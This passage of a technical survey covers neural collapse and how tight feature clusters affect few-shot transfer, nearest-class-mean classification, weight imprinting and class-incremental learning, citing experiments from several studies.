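CIFAR-FS and FC-100 contain the same kind of small photographs and nearly the same number of source classes, yet five-shot accuracy is 26 points lower on FC-100. The main difference is how they divide their classes. CIFAR-FS divides them at random, which fits the assumption that source and target classes come from one population, while FC-100 divides them by category, which violates it. FC-100 tasks are also harder because the target classes come from only four categories, so any five of them include at least two from the same category, and those two are likely to look alike. The 26-point drop therefore reflects both unfamiliar categories and the difficulty of telling similar classes apart, and a user with five species of mushroom would have both problems.

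Longer training sometimes lowered accuracy on the new classes. With 64 source classes and a learning rate that fell in steps, few-shot accuracy peaked at about 16,000 training steps on CIFAR-FS and 20,000 on Mini-ImageNet, shortly after the learning rate first dropped. The CDNV of the target classes reached its minimum around the same time, then rose slightly as accuracy slipped. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting its source classes too closely. They recovered some of the lost accuracy by keeping the network that did best on new images of the source classes during the first 60 epochs, which raised five-shot accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 72.4% to 74.7%.

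## When tighter clusters on the training classes make features worse for new ones

Galanti and colleagues attributed the late drop in few-shot accuracy to the network fitting its source classes too closely. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network learns to separate dogs from lorries and its features collapse completely, on new images as well as training images. Every photograph of a dog then has the same feature vector, whether it shows a poodle or a beagle. If we now want to tell five breeds apart, the NCM rule has five identical class means. Any other rule also gets the same input for every breed, so no rule can beat the 20% accuracy of random guessing, however many labelled examples we provide.

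Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) make the same argument in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 grouped into animals and objects. A fully collapsed network trained on these two groups has only two possible feature vectors, so a classifier built on them can output at most two of the ten labels and reach at most 20% accuracy.

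Real networks stop short of this limit, and partial collapse does not always make the features worse. The NCM rule only compares distances, so shrinking all the distances within the dog class by the same factor changes none of its decisions between breeds. Suppose the means of two equally common breeds are 4 apart, and each breed's images have a standard deviation of 1 along the line joining the means. The variance of the whole dog class along this line is then $4+1=5$. The table shows how three kinds of shrinkage change the error in telling the two breeds apart, assuming normally distributed features and known means.

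| Effect of training on the dog class | Gap between breed means | Standard deviation within a breed | Variance of the dog class | Error between breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.3% |
| All differences shrink tenfold | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| Breed differences shrink most | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.9% |
| Only the scatter within breeds shrinks | 4 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.003% |

Breeds are no harder to tell apart in the tightest dog cluster in the table than in the loosest. The effect of tightening depends on whether training removes the differences between breeds faster than other differences between photographs, such as pose and lighting. Neither kind of difference is needed to predict the label "dog".

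### Training images and new images

Most measurements of collapse use the training images. Hui and colleagues distinguished this from two kinds of collapse on new images of the same classes. In the strong kind, every new image ends up at the point for its most probable class, while in the weak kind it ends up at one of the class points, possibly the wrong one. Both definitions require this for any number of training images, if training runs long enough.

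Strong collapse is impossible in practice, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as any classifier could. Weak collapse is possible. Hui and colleagues show that any trained network can be given extra layers that replace its features with a vector that has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 everywhere else. The network's predictions don't change, so it stays as accurate on its source classes, but its features no longer contain any other information about the image.

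Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps, and divided the within-class variance by the variance of the class means. This ratio usually fell close to zero on the training images, though not for VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On test images it always levelled off clearly above zero. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using more images lowered the test ratio but raised the training ratio. They concluded that neural collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon and that its connection to generalisation is unclear.

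This objection depends on whether training time or the number of images goes to infinity. Hui and colleagues fix the number of images and let training continue forever. Galanti and colleagues, and Sakamoto and Sato, let the number of images per class grow, and their bounds on the gap between training and new images then shrink. The CIFAR-10 result fits both views, because a finite training set leaves some spread on new images and a larger one leaves less. The NCM rule works as long as the spread along the lines that join the class means is small. Incomplete collapse on test images also weakens the 20% argument, because the network's features still differ somewhat between breeds.

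Hui and colleagues therefore tested transfer by training a ResNet on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with only two labels, objects (aeroplane, car, ship, lorry) and animals (bird, cat, frog, horse). They then retrained copies saved at several points during training on 10,000 other images with all eight labels. The more the saved network had collapsed on its training images, the lower its accuracy on the eight classes. They found the same result with a small fully connected network trained first on odd against even MNIST digits and then on all ten.

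The saved copies differ in training time as well as in collapse, so anything else that changes late in training could explain the drop. Hui and colleagues also retrained all the layers, because probes on the frozen features did much worse. Their results therefore show that a collapsed network is a poorer starting point for further training, but not that its frozen features have poorer class means.

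### Losses that help on the source classes and hurt elsewhere

Changing the loss instead of the training time gives a cleaner comparison. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained eight 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet with each of nine losses. These included plain cross-entropy, label smoothing, a sigmoid loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and a cosine loss that compares only the angles between features and weight vectors. They tuned each loss for accuracy on ImageNet.

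They then froze the networks and classified eight other image datasets with a linear probe and with a nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a vote among the closest labelled images. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the networks, continuing to train all the layers on each new dataset. The table averages each method's results over the eight datasets.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Probe on frozen features | Nearest neighbours on frozen features | Fine-tuned network |
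|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 76.0% | 63.7% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 74.3% | 63.2% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 74.6% | 62.4% | 86.3% |
| Scores scaled to a fixed length | 77.8% | 69.9% | 57.1% | 85.2% |
| Cosine | 77.9% | 65.8% | 52.8% | 85.1% |
| Squared loss | 77.2% | 48.3% | 38.6% | 85.6% |

Every alternative to cross-entropy improved ImageNet accuracy, significantly in every case except the squared loss, but transferred worse on average when the features were frozen. The losses that raised ImageNet accuracy also separated the ImageNet classes more and reduced the variation within them. Higher ImageNet accuracy alone can't explain the worse transfer, because the squared loss barely improved on cross-entropy on ImageNet but transferred far worse than any other loss.

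The nearest-neighbour results are the most relevant to class means because nearest-class-mean classification also relies on distances. Training with the cosine loss lowered the nearest-neighbour score by 10.9 points and the probe's by 10.1. A probe with enough labelled data can magnify small differences between classes, so the similar drops suggest that training removed some useful differences rather than only shrinking them.

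The individual datasets fit the dog example. Pets contains cat and dog breeds, and ImageNet's source classes include many dog breeds. On Pets, six of the eight alternatives matched or beat cross-entropy with a probe, and label smoothing raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 88.8% to 91.5%. Cars contains individual car models, which ImageNet groups into a few broad classes such as sports car and minivan. All the alternatives did worse than cross-entropy on Cars. Probe accuracy was 60.3% with cross-entropy, 54.8% with label smoothing, 36.7% with the cosine loss and 15.3% with the squared loss.

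Fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences between the networks. Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer and found that the choice of loss had affected only about the last third of the layers, which fine-tuning can retrain. A user who computes a few class means on a frozen network can't retrain those layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, got a similar result on a smaller scale. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, measured NC1 on the source images, then trained a probe on the frozen features to classify CIFAR-10. In two of the networks, they placed a projection head, a small set of extra layers that they removed after training, between the features and the loss.

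| Training on CIFAR-100 | NC1 on the source classes | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.001 | 54.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.771 | 71.2% |
| Supervised contrastive loss, linear projection head | 0.792 | 69.9% |
| Supervised contrastive loss, two-layer projection head | 2.991 | 79.5% |

With a projection head, the loss can collapse the head's outputs while the features below it keep more of their variety. But looser clusters on the source classes don't always improve transfer, since an untrained network has a very large NC1 and useless features. Li and colleagues also varied the strength of data augmentation and of adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it. Transfer improved as NC1 on the source classes rose to about 1, and beyond that the relation disappeared. In another set of networks, transfer kept improving past an NC1 of 2.

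None of these experiments changes the source spread alone, because each loss also changes the length of the features, how many units are active, and the arrangement of the class means. Eight runs per loss and two kinds of classifier give strong evidence that something about these losses damages frozen features, but they don't show that tight clusters are the cause.

### Spotting unfamiliar images

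Tight clusters on the training classes help a network detect images that belong to none of those classes, a benefit that transfer tests don't measure. A system may need this ability before anyone can label examples of a new class. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) studied both detection and transfer in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They measured detection error as the share of unfamiliar images that a network accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, and transfer error as the error of a probe trained on the network's frozen features for a new dataset.

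In a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, layers with a higher NC1, meaning looser clusters, had a higher error in detecting images from unfamiliar classes (a correlation of 0.77) and a lower transfer error (−0.60). If the training classes fill only a few small regions of feature space, an unfamiliar image is more likely to land outside them, but the same compression discards details that could distinguish new classes.

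Harun and colleagues then built networks that do the two jobs in different parts. The main part, the encoder, is trained with an extra loss term that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch, which counteracts collapse. The encoder is followed by a projector, two frozen layers whose weights form a simplex pattern and encourage collapse. The table compares the two parts with a plain network of the same type, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets.

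| Network | Part | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Plain network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | Plain network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer | Plain network | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
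| | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

Within each network, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder, detects unfamiliar images better and transfers worse. But the projector also sits deeper, and its frozen weights were designed to hinder transfer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of collapse from the effects of depth and design. The pattern is much weaker between networks. The transformer's encoder has more than twice the NC1 of the plain transformer but almost the same transfer error. The VGG encoder detects unfamiliar images better than the plain VGG, although its clusters are much looser.

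Another of their tests showed that looser clusters alone did not produce the gain over the plain VGG, which seems to depend on the kind of normalisation. The encoder uses group normalisation, which rescales activations separately for each image. The usual batch normalisation relies on statistics from the training data, which may not suit unfamiliar images. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalisation in their VGG design, NC1 was 1.40, nearly double the plain network's, but the transfer error was 52.0%, slightly worse than the plain network's. Switching to group normalisation cut the error to 41.9%.

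### Clustering measured on the target classes

The measures of collapse so far have all used the source classes, but Li and colleagues also measured NC1 on the target images, using the target labels, before any training on the target task. Across publicly available ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet models trained on ImageNet, lower NC1 on these images was associated with higher probe accuracy on the target classes. The same held across the layers of a single ResNet or vision transformer, where the relation was nearly linear. Among three networks compared on few-shot tasks, those with lower NC1 on the query images were more accurate. On Mini-ImageNet, five-shot accuracy ranged from 69.1% for a four-layer network to 77.2% for the best network.

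The error formula for the NCM rule predicts the correlation between NC1 and accuracy, because for two equally common classes NC1 is twice their average directional CDNV, which bounds the error when the means are known. The correlation confirms that the geometry matters, but we can't infer from it what kind of training produces good geometry on new classes.

Li and colleagues' own results show limits to what NC1 can predict. In a group of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, NC1 measured on CIFAR-10 predicted probe accuracy on aircraft, textures and pets. The relation was much less clear when they measured NC1 on each of those datasets instead. They suggest this is because NC1 is less sensitive when it is large. Another possibility is that NC1 on CIFAR-10 mostly tracked how well each network had learned its original task, since CIFAR-10 images resemble the source images.

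The other result comes from retraining a 50-layer ResNet on the pet breeds. With the features frozen, NC1 was 1.49 and a probe was 90.9% accurate. Retraining a single block of layers, with a shortcut connection from it to the last layer, lowered NC1 to 0.39 and raised accuracy to 92.1%. Retraining the whole network lowered NC1 further, to 0.12, but accuracy fell to 86.3%. NC1 here was measured on the target training images, and a large network can cluster a few thousand of those tightly without doing the same for new images. Hui and colleagues found the same gap on source classes. The settings for full retraining also came from CIFAR-10, so better tuning might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

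In *How Far Pre-trained Models Are from Neural Collapse on the Target Dataset*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used the idea to choose among pretrained networks without fine-tuning each one. Their score adds up three measurements on the target data: how little the images of a class vary, how close the features are to the best arrangement for the class sizes, and how much probability a rule based on class means and a shared covariance gives to the correct class. They compared the ranking by this score with the ranking by accuracy after fine-tuning. Their measure of agreement was a version of Kendall's rank correlation that gives more weight to the top places and is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Over 11 datasets, the correlation averaged 0.726 for 11 networks trained with labels and 0.719 for 10 trained without, compared with 0.663 and 0.708 for the best competing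 method.

The score performed unevenly, and its correlation was only 0.036 on aircraft for the networks trained without labels. The within-class variation term contributed the least of the score's three components.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the measurements on source images, and the correlation between within-class variation and transfer changed sign. Networks with more variation within source classes tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.725), as did networks that classified source images more accurately with the rule based on class means (0.598). These two results make sense together if the extra variation in good networks is mostly perpendicular to the lines between source means. It then reduces accuracy on the source classes only slightly and remains available for separating new ones.

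Source collapse and target clustering are therefore different quantities, and distinguishing them resolves much of the apparent dispute. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each found that transfer improves with tight target classes and, up to a point, with loose source classes. When Galanti and colleagues added source classes, they saw the same combination of looser source clusters and tighter target clusters. This doesn't contradict their bound, because the source CDNV is only one of its terms.

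But the networks that Wang and colleagues ranked differ in size, design and source accuracy. A large ResNet may transfer better than a small MobileNet for many reasons, and its looser source clusters may reflect those reasons without contributing to the better transfer.

### Smooth feature maps

Some changes to training may tighten source and target classes together. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, studied how sharply the features respond to small changes in the input pixels. Their measure, geometric complexity, is the average squared size of the feature map's gradient:

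$$\text{GC}=\mathbb E_x\,\|\nabla_x h(x)\|_F^2 .$$

They assume a Poincaré inequality, which says that the variance of any smooth function of the input is at most a constant $c$ times its average squared gradient. A map that changes slowly can't spread similar images far apart. For $C$ source classes with distances $d_{ij}$ between their means, they derive

$$\text{average CDNV}\ \le\ \frac{c\,\text{GC}}{C-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac1{d_{ij}^2}.$$

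In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight decay all lowered geometric complexity, and the average CDNV fell with it.

These measurements are better evidence than the bound, which can't show that collapse has happened if the inequality holds for all the classes taken together, as the result assumes. In that case $c\,\text{GC}$ is at least the total variance of the features, which includes the variance between class means, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$. For equal-sized classes, the squared distances between means add up to $2C^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$ over all ordered pairs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

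$$\sum_{i\ne j}\frac1{d_{ij}^2}\ \ge\ \frac{(C-1)^2}{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)} .$$

The right-hand side of the bound is therefore at least $(C-1)/2$, or 4.5 for ten classes, even if every class has shrunk to a point. Applying the Poincaré inequality within each class would avoid the problem.

Munn and colleagues extend the bound to target classes, but only when each target class is a mixture of source classes, as "dog" is a mixture of breeds. In the case at the start of this section, "dog" is the source class and the breeds are the target classes, so their result does not apply.

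Full collapse can cause trouble even when the condition holds. Suppose that the source classes are breeds and models of lorry, all collapsed into an exact simplex pattern with distance $D$ between any two means. The target classes are "dog" and "lorry", each made up of $s$ source classes. The $s$ points of a target class lie at a squared distance of $D^2(s-1)/(2s)$ from their average, and the squared distance between the two averages is $D^2/s$, so the CDNV is

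$$\frac{D^2(s-1)/(2s)}{D^2/s}=\frac{s-1}{2}.$$

With ten source classes in each new class, the CDNV is 4.5. The directional CDNV is zero, because all the dog breeds lie at the same position along the line between the two class means. The NCM rule is therefore perfect when it uses the true means. With one labelled example per class, it is right only 55% of the time, because a beagle, for example, is exactly as far from a labelled poodle as from a labelled lorry. With five examples per class, it is right about 69% of the time.

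In this example, the features get worse for new classes because the class means are symmetric. In ordinary networks, the means of similar classes stay closer together, so a labelled poodle helps to classify a beagle. An exact simplex removes that help because it places all the means equally far apart.

Munn and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR-FS with an 18-layer ResNet and on Mini-ImageNet with a VGG. Networks with lower geometric complexity had tighter target classes and higher accuracy on new tasks. This happened even though the target classes in these benchmarks don't meet the theorem's condition that they be mixtures of the source classes. One explanation is that smoothness affects every image, including those of unfamiliar classes, and reduces the scatter within those classes, as in the last row of the breed table. But learning rate, batch size and weight decay also affect how well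 a network learns its source task, which alone could explain the better transfer.

### Training for collapse on purpose

Koromilas and colleagues give the most direct evidence in favour of collapse. They froze networks trained with several losses and fitted linear classifiers on eight other datasets. Average accuracy was 67.0% with cross-entropy and 68.7% when the features and weights were scaled to length one. Their own loss, which also compares each class's weight vector with the images of other classes in the batch, averaged 70.7%. It beat cross-entropy on seven of the eight datasets, with the largest gain on Cars, from 25.9% to 38.1%.

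A network trained with a head fixed in the simplex pattern did far worse, at 54.6%. On CIFAR-100, this method had brought the class means much closer to the simplex pattern than cross-entropy had (an effective rank of 94.8 out of 99, against 57.1), and the images of each class closer together. By these measures it collapsed more than cross-entropy and less than the new loss, yet it transferred worse than both, so collapse alone can't explain the gain from the new loss. The collapse measurements also come from networks trained on small CIFAR images, while the transfer test starts from a larger dataset.

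The result for scaled features also contradicts Kornblith and colleagues, whose cosine loss is almost the same apart from a bias for each class. The table shows average probe accuracy on the six datasets that appear in both studies.

| Training loss | Kornblith and colleagues | Koromilas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| Features and weights scaled to length one | 71.1% | 68.7% |
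| Koromilas and colleagues' new loss | not tested | 71.3% |

Scaling lowers accuracy by more than 10 points in one study and raises it by about 2 in the other. The baselines differ even more than these effects. Cross-entropy reaches 60.3% on Cars and 92.0% on Pets in the 2021 study, but 25.9% and 67.0% in the 2026 one. The new loss is the best in its own comparison but still about 10 points behind the 2021 cross-entropy networks.

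The gap could come from the original training or from how the researchers fitted the probes. Kornblith and colleagues chose each probe's weight penalty on held-out images, and their baseline was strong, so a poor probe is less likely to explain their result. The gap could also come from the temperature, the number that divides the cosines before the loss turns them into probabilities. Kornblith and colleagues report that changing it alone has a large effect on how far the classes separate, so two studies of the same loss may have trained very different features. Until someone varies the temperature with the rest of the set-up held fixed, the claim that training for collapse improves transfer rests on a comparison with a weak baseline.

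Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed features may work poorly for finer divisions of a source class, which their transfer test was not designed to measure. Hui and colleagues tested finer divisions but retrained the whole network. A more decisive experiment would train the same network on the same images, once with coarse labels and once with fine ones, vary the source spread while holding source accuracy constant, and then apply the NCM rule to the frozen features. Based on the dog example, any harm from tighter clusters should be greatest for target classes that split a source class.

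## Nearest-class-mean rules in use, and how they are corrected

The clusters of new classes are usually looser than those of the source classes, stretch further in some directions than in others, and sometimes split into several parts, so practitioners rarely apply the NCM rule to raw features. They rescale the features, account for cluster shape, or keep several means per class. Each change corrects a particular defect, so the size of the improvement is evidence about the geometry.

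### Feature length and the choice of origin

The simplest corrections come from older few-shot work. In *SimpleShot*, Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary classifiers on the 64 source classes of Mini-ImageNet and applied the NCM rule to 10,000 random five-way tasks. They tried the rule on raw features, on features scaled to length one, and on features scaled to length one after subtracting the average feature vector of the source images.

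| Network | Labelled examples per class | Raw features | Length one | Centred, then length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 1 | 33.2% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| | 5 | 63.3% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 1 | 57.3% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| | 5 | 79.0% | 81.0% | 80.3% |
| DenseNet | 1 | 57.8% | 61.5% | 64.3% |
| | 5 | 80.4% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

Ordinary training only loosely constrains the length of a feature vector. If we double an image's features, a linear head without biases doubles all of its scores, so the predicted class stays the same. Under the NCM rule, a change in length can change the prediction. Suppose the one labelled image of class A has features $(8,2)$, the one of class B has $(1,2)$, and a new image of class A has $(2,0.5)$. The new image points in the same direction as A's example, but its squared distance to A is 38.25 and to B only 3.25, so the rule picks B. If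 we first scale all feature vectors to unit length, the distance to A is zero and the rule picks A.

Averaging several labelled examples reduces this problem because one unusually long vector affects the average less. This fits the table, where scaling helps much more with one example than with several.

Centring alone never changes an NCM decision, but it does change the angles between vectors, and only those angles matter once the vectors are scaled to unit length. In many convolutional networks no feature can be negative, so all images share a large common component, which makes the angles small. For example, the means $(11,10)$ and $(10,11)$ are about 5 degrees apart, but subtracting $(10,10)$ from both makes them 90 degrees apart.

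*SimpleShot* also applies the corrections to a network trained with the loss of Snell and colleagues, which already uses distances to class means. Scaling left its one-shot accuracy at 49.6%, and centring and scaling together raised it only to 50.1%. The large gains elsewhere therefore come from a mismatch between a network trained to classify by inner products and a rule that uses distances.

### Nearest neighbours and trained heads

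The other well-known few-shot result from this period seems to favour trained heads. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared a nearest-neighbour rule with logistic regression, a linear head fitted with the cross-entropy loss, on the frozen features of a 12-layer ResNet. On Mini-ImageNet, logistic regression scored 58.7% and the nearest-neighbour rule 56.3% with one example per class, and 78.3% and 70.0% with five. Scaling the features to length one nearly closed the gap with one example per class, but logistic regression stayed well ahead with five.

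The nearest-neighbour and NCM rules are the same with one example per class but differ with five, and Tian and colleagues do not say that they averaged the five examples. In *SimpleShot*, class means of raw features scored 77.0% to 80.4% with ResNets, a DenseNet and other networks of moderate size, far above the 70.0% that Tian and colleagues report for nearest neighbour. The 8-point gap therefore probably comes more from the lack of averaging than from any weakness of class means. Logistic regression on scaled features scored 79.3%, and centred and scaled class means from an 18-layer ResNet in *SimpleShot* scored 80.0%, though the two networks and their training differed.

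Trained heads have a clearer advantage when there are many labelled images, as the more recent comparisons show.

### Writing class means into the head

Because the NCM rule is a linear head, we can add a class to an existing network by writing its mean into the last layer as a new weight vector. Qi, Brown and Lowe named this weight imprinting in 2018. They scaled the features and the means to length one, which makes the biases equal, so they could leave them out. Google offers imprinting in the software for its Coral chips, which run networks on small devices, so that a user can add a class on the device from a few examples.

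Westerhoff, Atefi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Weight Imprinting*, compared the variants of this method in about 500,000 runs. They froze two ResNets and two transformers pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and used them to classify handwritten digits, clothes and small photographs from CIFAR-10. Their averages are over the four networks and 12 tasks built from these datasets.

| Rule on the frozen features | Average accuracy |
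|---|---|
| Largest inner product with the unscaled class means, no biases | 67.7% |
| Nearest class mean by ordinary distance | 86.6% |
| Class means and features scaled to length one | 86.8% |
| 20 means per class | 91.1% |
| Vote among the 5 nearest of all training images | 93.7% |
| Linear head fitted with the squared loss | 94.5% |

The rules in the first two rows use the same means but differ by 19 points. The inner-product rule omits the term $-\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2$, so it picks classes with long means too often, as in the example of three means on a line. Scaling the means to length one has almost the same effect as restoring the term.

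In the tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, the fitted head is 7.7 points better than the best single-mean rule. The average gap was 4.7 points for the image models that Avidan and colleagues tested on ImageNet classes. Westerhoff and colleagues tested on digits and clothes, which look nothing like most ImageNet classes, and this probably explains part of the larger gap. The two studies also used different networks and fitted the heads differently.

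### When several means beat one

Westerhoff and colleagues used $k$-means clustering to get 20 means for each class. The algorithm starts with 20 points, assigns each image of the class to the closest one, moves each point to the average of its images, and repeats until little changes. A new image takes the label of the closest mean from any class. The boundary between two classes can now bend, because it is made of pieces of many flat boundaries.

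Averaging matters as much as the number of points. Five means per class gave 89.2% accuracy, but 20 randomly chosen images per class gave 82.1%, which is worse than a single mean. Twenty real images chosen to lie at the centres of clusters gave 87.0%, about the same as one mean. Several means beat a single mean only when there were enough images to average, roughly 50 per class for digits and clothes and around 200 for CIFAR-10.

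The next experiment controlled the number of clusters in a class. The group took 100 random ImageNet classes, merged them into ten labels of $d$ classes each, for $d$ from 1 to 10, and varied the number of means per label. Accuracy peaked on all four networks when the number of means equalled $d$.

The simplex pattern helps explain the peak. Suppose that the source classes form round clusters whose means are all $D$ apart, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and $D=10\sigma$. If each class keeps its own mean, the nearest boundary is 5 standard deviations away. Averaging ten classes into one mean per label leaves the label means only $D/\sqrt{10}\approx3.2\sigma$ apart, so the boundary is 1.6 standard deviations away and the rule confuses two labels about 6% of the time. Clustering with ten means per label recovers the original classes and the wide gaps between them.

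This links imprinting to collapse. NC1 rose linearly with $d$, because the spread within a merged label includes the distances between its source classes as well as the spread within each of them. Across all the networks and datasets, the gain from using five means instead of one had a rank correlation of 0.82 with NC1, and it became substantial once NC1 exceeded 1. Among the unmerged tasks from other datasets, CIFAR-10 had the lowest NC1, and extra means hardly changed its accuracy.

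But NC1 is only a rough guide, since a linear fit of the gains against its logarithm explained just 36% of their variation. A single long, thin cluster also has a high NC1, and splitting it into several round ones is an inefficient way to describe it. In the digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 tasks, the fitted head beat 20 means with just one weight vector per class. Fitting such a head to 20 clusters per class lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 91.2%. Much of the single-mean rule's error in these tasks therefore seems to come from boundaries at the wrong angle.

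### Adding classes in sequence

A trained head has a different problem when classes arrive a few at a time and the old images are no longer available. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the weight vector of class $c$ for an image with features $h$ and label $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CE}}}{\partial w_c}=(p_c-\mathbf 1[c=y])\,h,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the head gives to class $c$. If every image in the current batch belongs to a new class, the indicator is zero for all the old classes. Each step then moves their weight vectors away from the features of the new images, and nothing pulls them back. The head soon assigns almost everything to the newest classes. Class means do not compete in this way.

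*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) used class means while the features were still changing. Its 32-layer ResNet learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in steps, and the method kept at most 2,000 old images, or 20 per class by the end. The training loss penalised changes in the network's outputs for old classes. After each step, the method recomputed the class means from the stored images, so the means changed with the features, unlike the weight vectors of a classification head, which are separate parameters.

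The table compares the two classifiers on the same features, with the accuracy averaged over all the steps.

| New classes per step | Means of the stored images | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0% | 36.6% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 64.1% | 59.3% |
| 20 | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 68.6% | 68.2% |

The classification head is nearly as accurate as the class means when classes are added in two large steps, but 20 points less accurate when they are added in 50 small ones. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that a network retrained on each batch without any protection against forgetting predicted only classes from the last batch. With two classes per step, computing the means from all the old training images, which a real system could not keep, raised accuracy from 57.0% to 59.3%, so storing only a small part of those images lost little accuracy.

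If we freeze a strong pretrained network, the means never need recomputing and the order of the classes makes no difference. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, tested this with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Their method, SimpleCIL, copies each new class mean into the classification head and trains nothing. After the last step, its accuracy was 81.3% on CIFAR-100 and 86.7% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. DualPrompt, which trains small extra inputs to the same transformer, reached 81.2% and 66.5%, and plain retraining reached 20.2% and 14.0%.

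Class means computed from frozen features do not always give the best accuracy. LAE, another method that adapts the network, scored 87.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons, graffiti and origami, LAE scored 63.2% and SimpleCIL 54.6%. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the usual test datasets overlap with the pretraining images, which makes frozen features look better than they would on unfamiliar images.

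In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (December 2025), Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann measured how much of the forgetting happens in the head. They trained ResNets and vision transformers on sequences of tasks while replaying a fraction of the old images, and compared the network's own head with a linear probe fitted to the frozen features of the old tasks. Replaying a small set of images was enough to keep the old classes separable by the probe, but the head still forgot them, and the gap between head and probe closed only when nearly all the old images were replayed. Pretrained networks lost almost no separability.

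Neural collapse on the stored images contributes to this gap. A small stored set collapses tightly, so its features vary in very few directions and many heads classify it perfectly. Most of these heads misclassify old images that are no longer in memory, whose features still vary in the other directions. The means of the stored images also lie farther from the centre than the true class means, which affects the NCM rule too if it uses the stored-image means.

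Lanzillotta and colleagues separated these two errors using linear discriminant analysis, which uses class means and a shared covariance matrix. Replacing the true means with those of the stored images lowered accuracy. Replacing the true covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the method into the NCM rule when classes are equally common, lowered accuracy sharply. So the NCM rule classifies poorly even with exact class means when the spread around them is uneven.

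### Measuring distance in units of spread

Suppose the features of every class have a standard deviation of 5 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Class A has its mean at $(0,0)$ and class B at $(4,4)$. An input at $(5,1)$ has squared distances of 26 to A and 10 to B, so the NCM rule picks B. But the input is one standard deviation from A's mean in each direction, which is ordinary for an input from A, while inputs from B rarely lie three standard deviations from their mean in the second direction, as this one does.

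Whitening corrects for this as follows:

1. Subtract from each labelled feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of what remains, pooled over all classes.
2. Find the perpendicular directions along which $\Sigma$ has no correlations, and the variance in each.
3. Express every feature vector in these directions and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.
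4. Apply the NCM rule in the new coordinates.

In the example, the input moves to $(1,1)$, A stays at $(0,0)$ and B moves to $(0.8,4)$. The squared distances become 2 and 9.04, and the rule picks A. We can get the same numbers without changing coordinates from the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

If all classes share one $\Sigma$, the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ is the same for every class and drops out, as $\|h\|^2$ did before. The rule is again a linear head, with $w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and $b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, but the boundary is no longer perpendicular to the line between the means. In the example, this tilt cuts the error with normal features from about 22% to 2%.

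The gain depends on the shape of the clusters. With $\Delta$ the difference between the two means and $\tilde V$ the directional CDNV, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\tilde V},$$

so with a known covariance, whitening never brings the boundary closer in standard deviations. The two sides are equal when the line between the means is one of the perpendicular directions from step 2. This always holds for round clusters, so whitening gives them nothing.

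### Why new classes gain more

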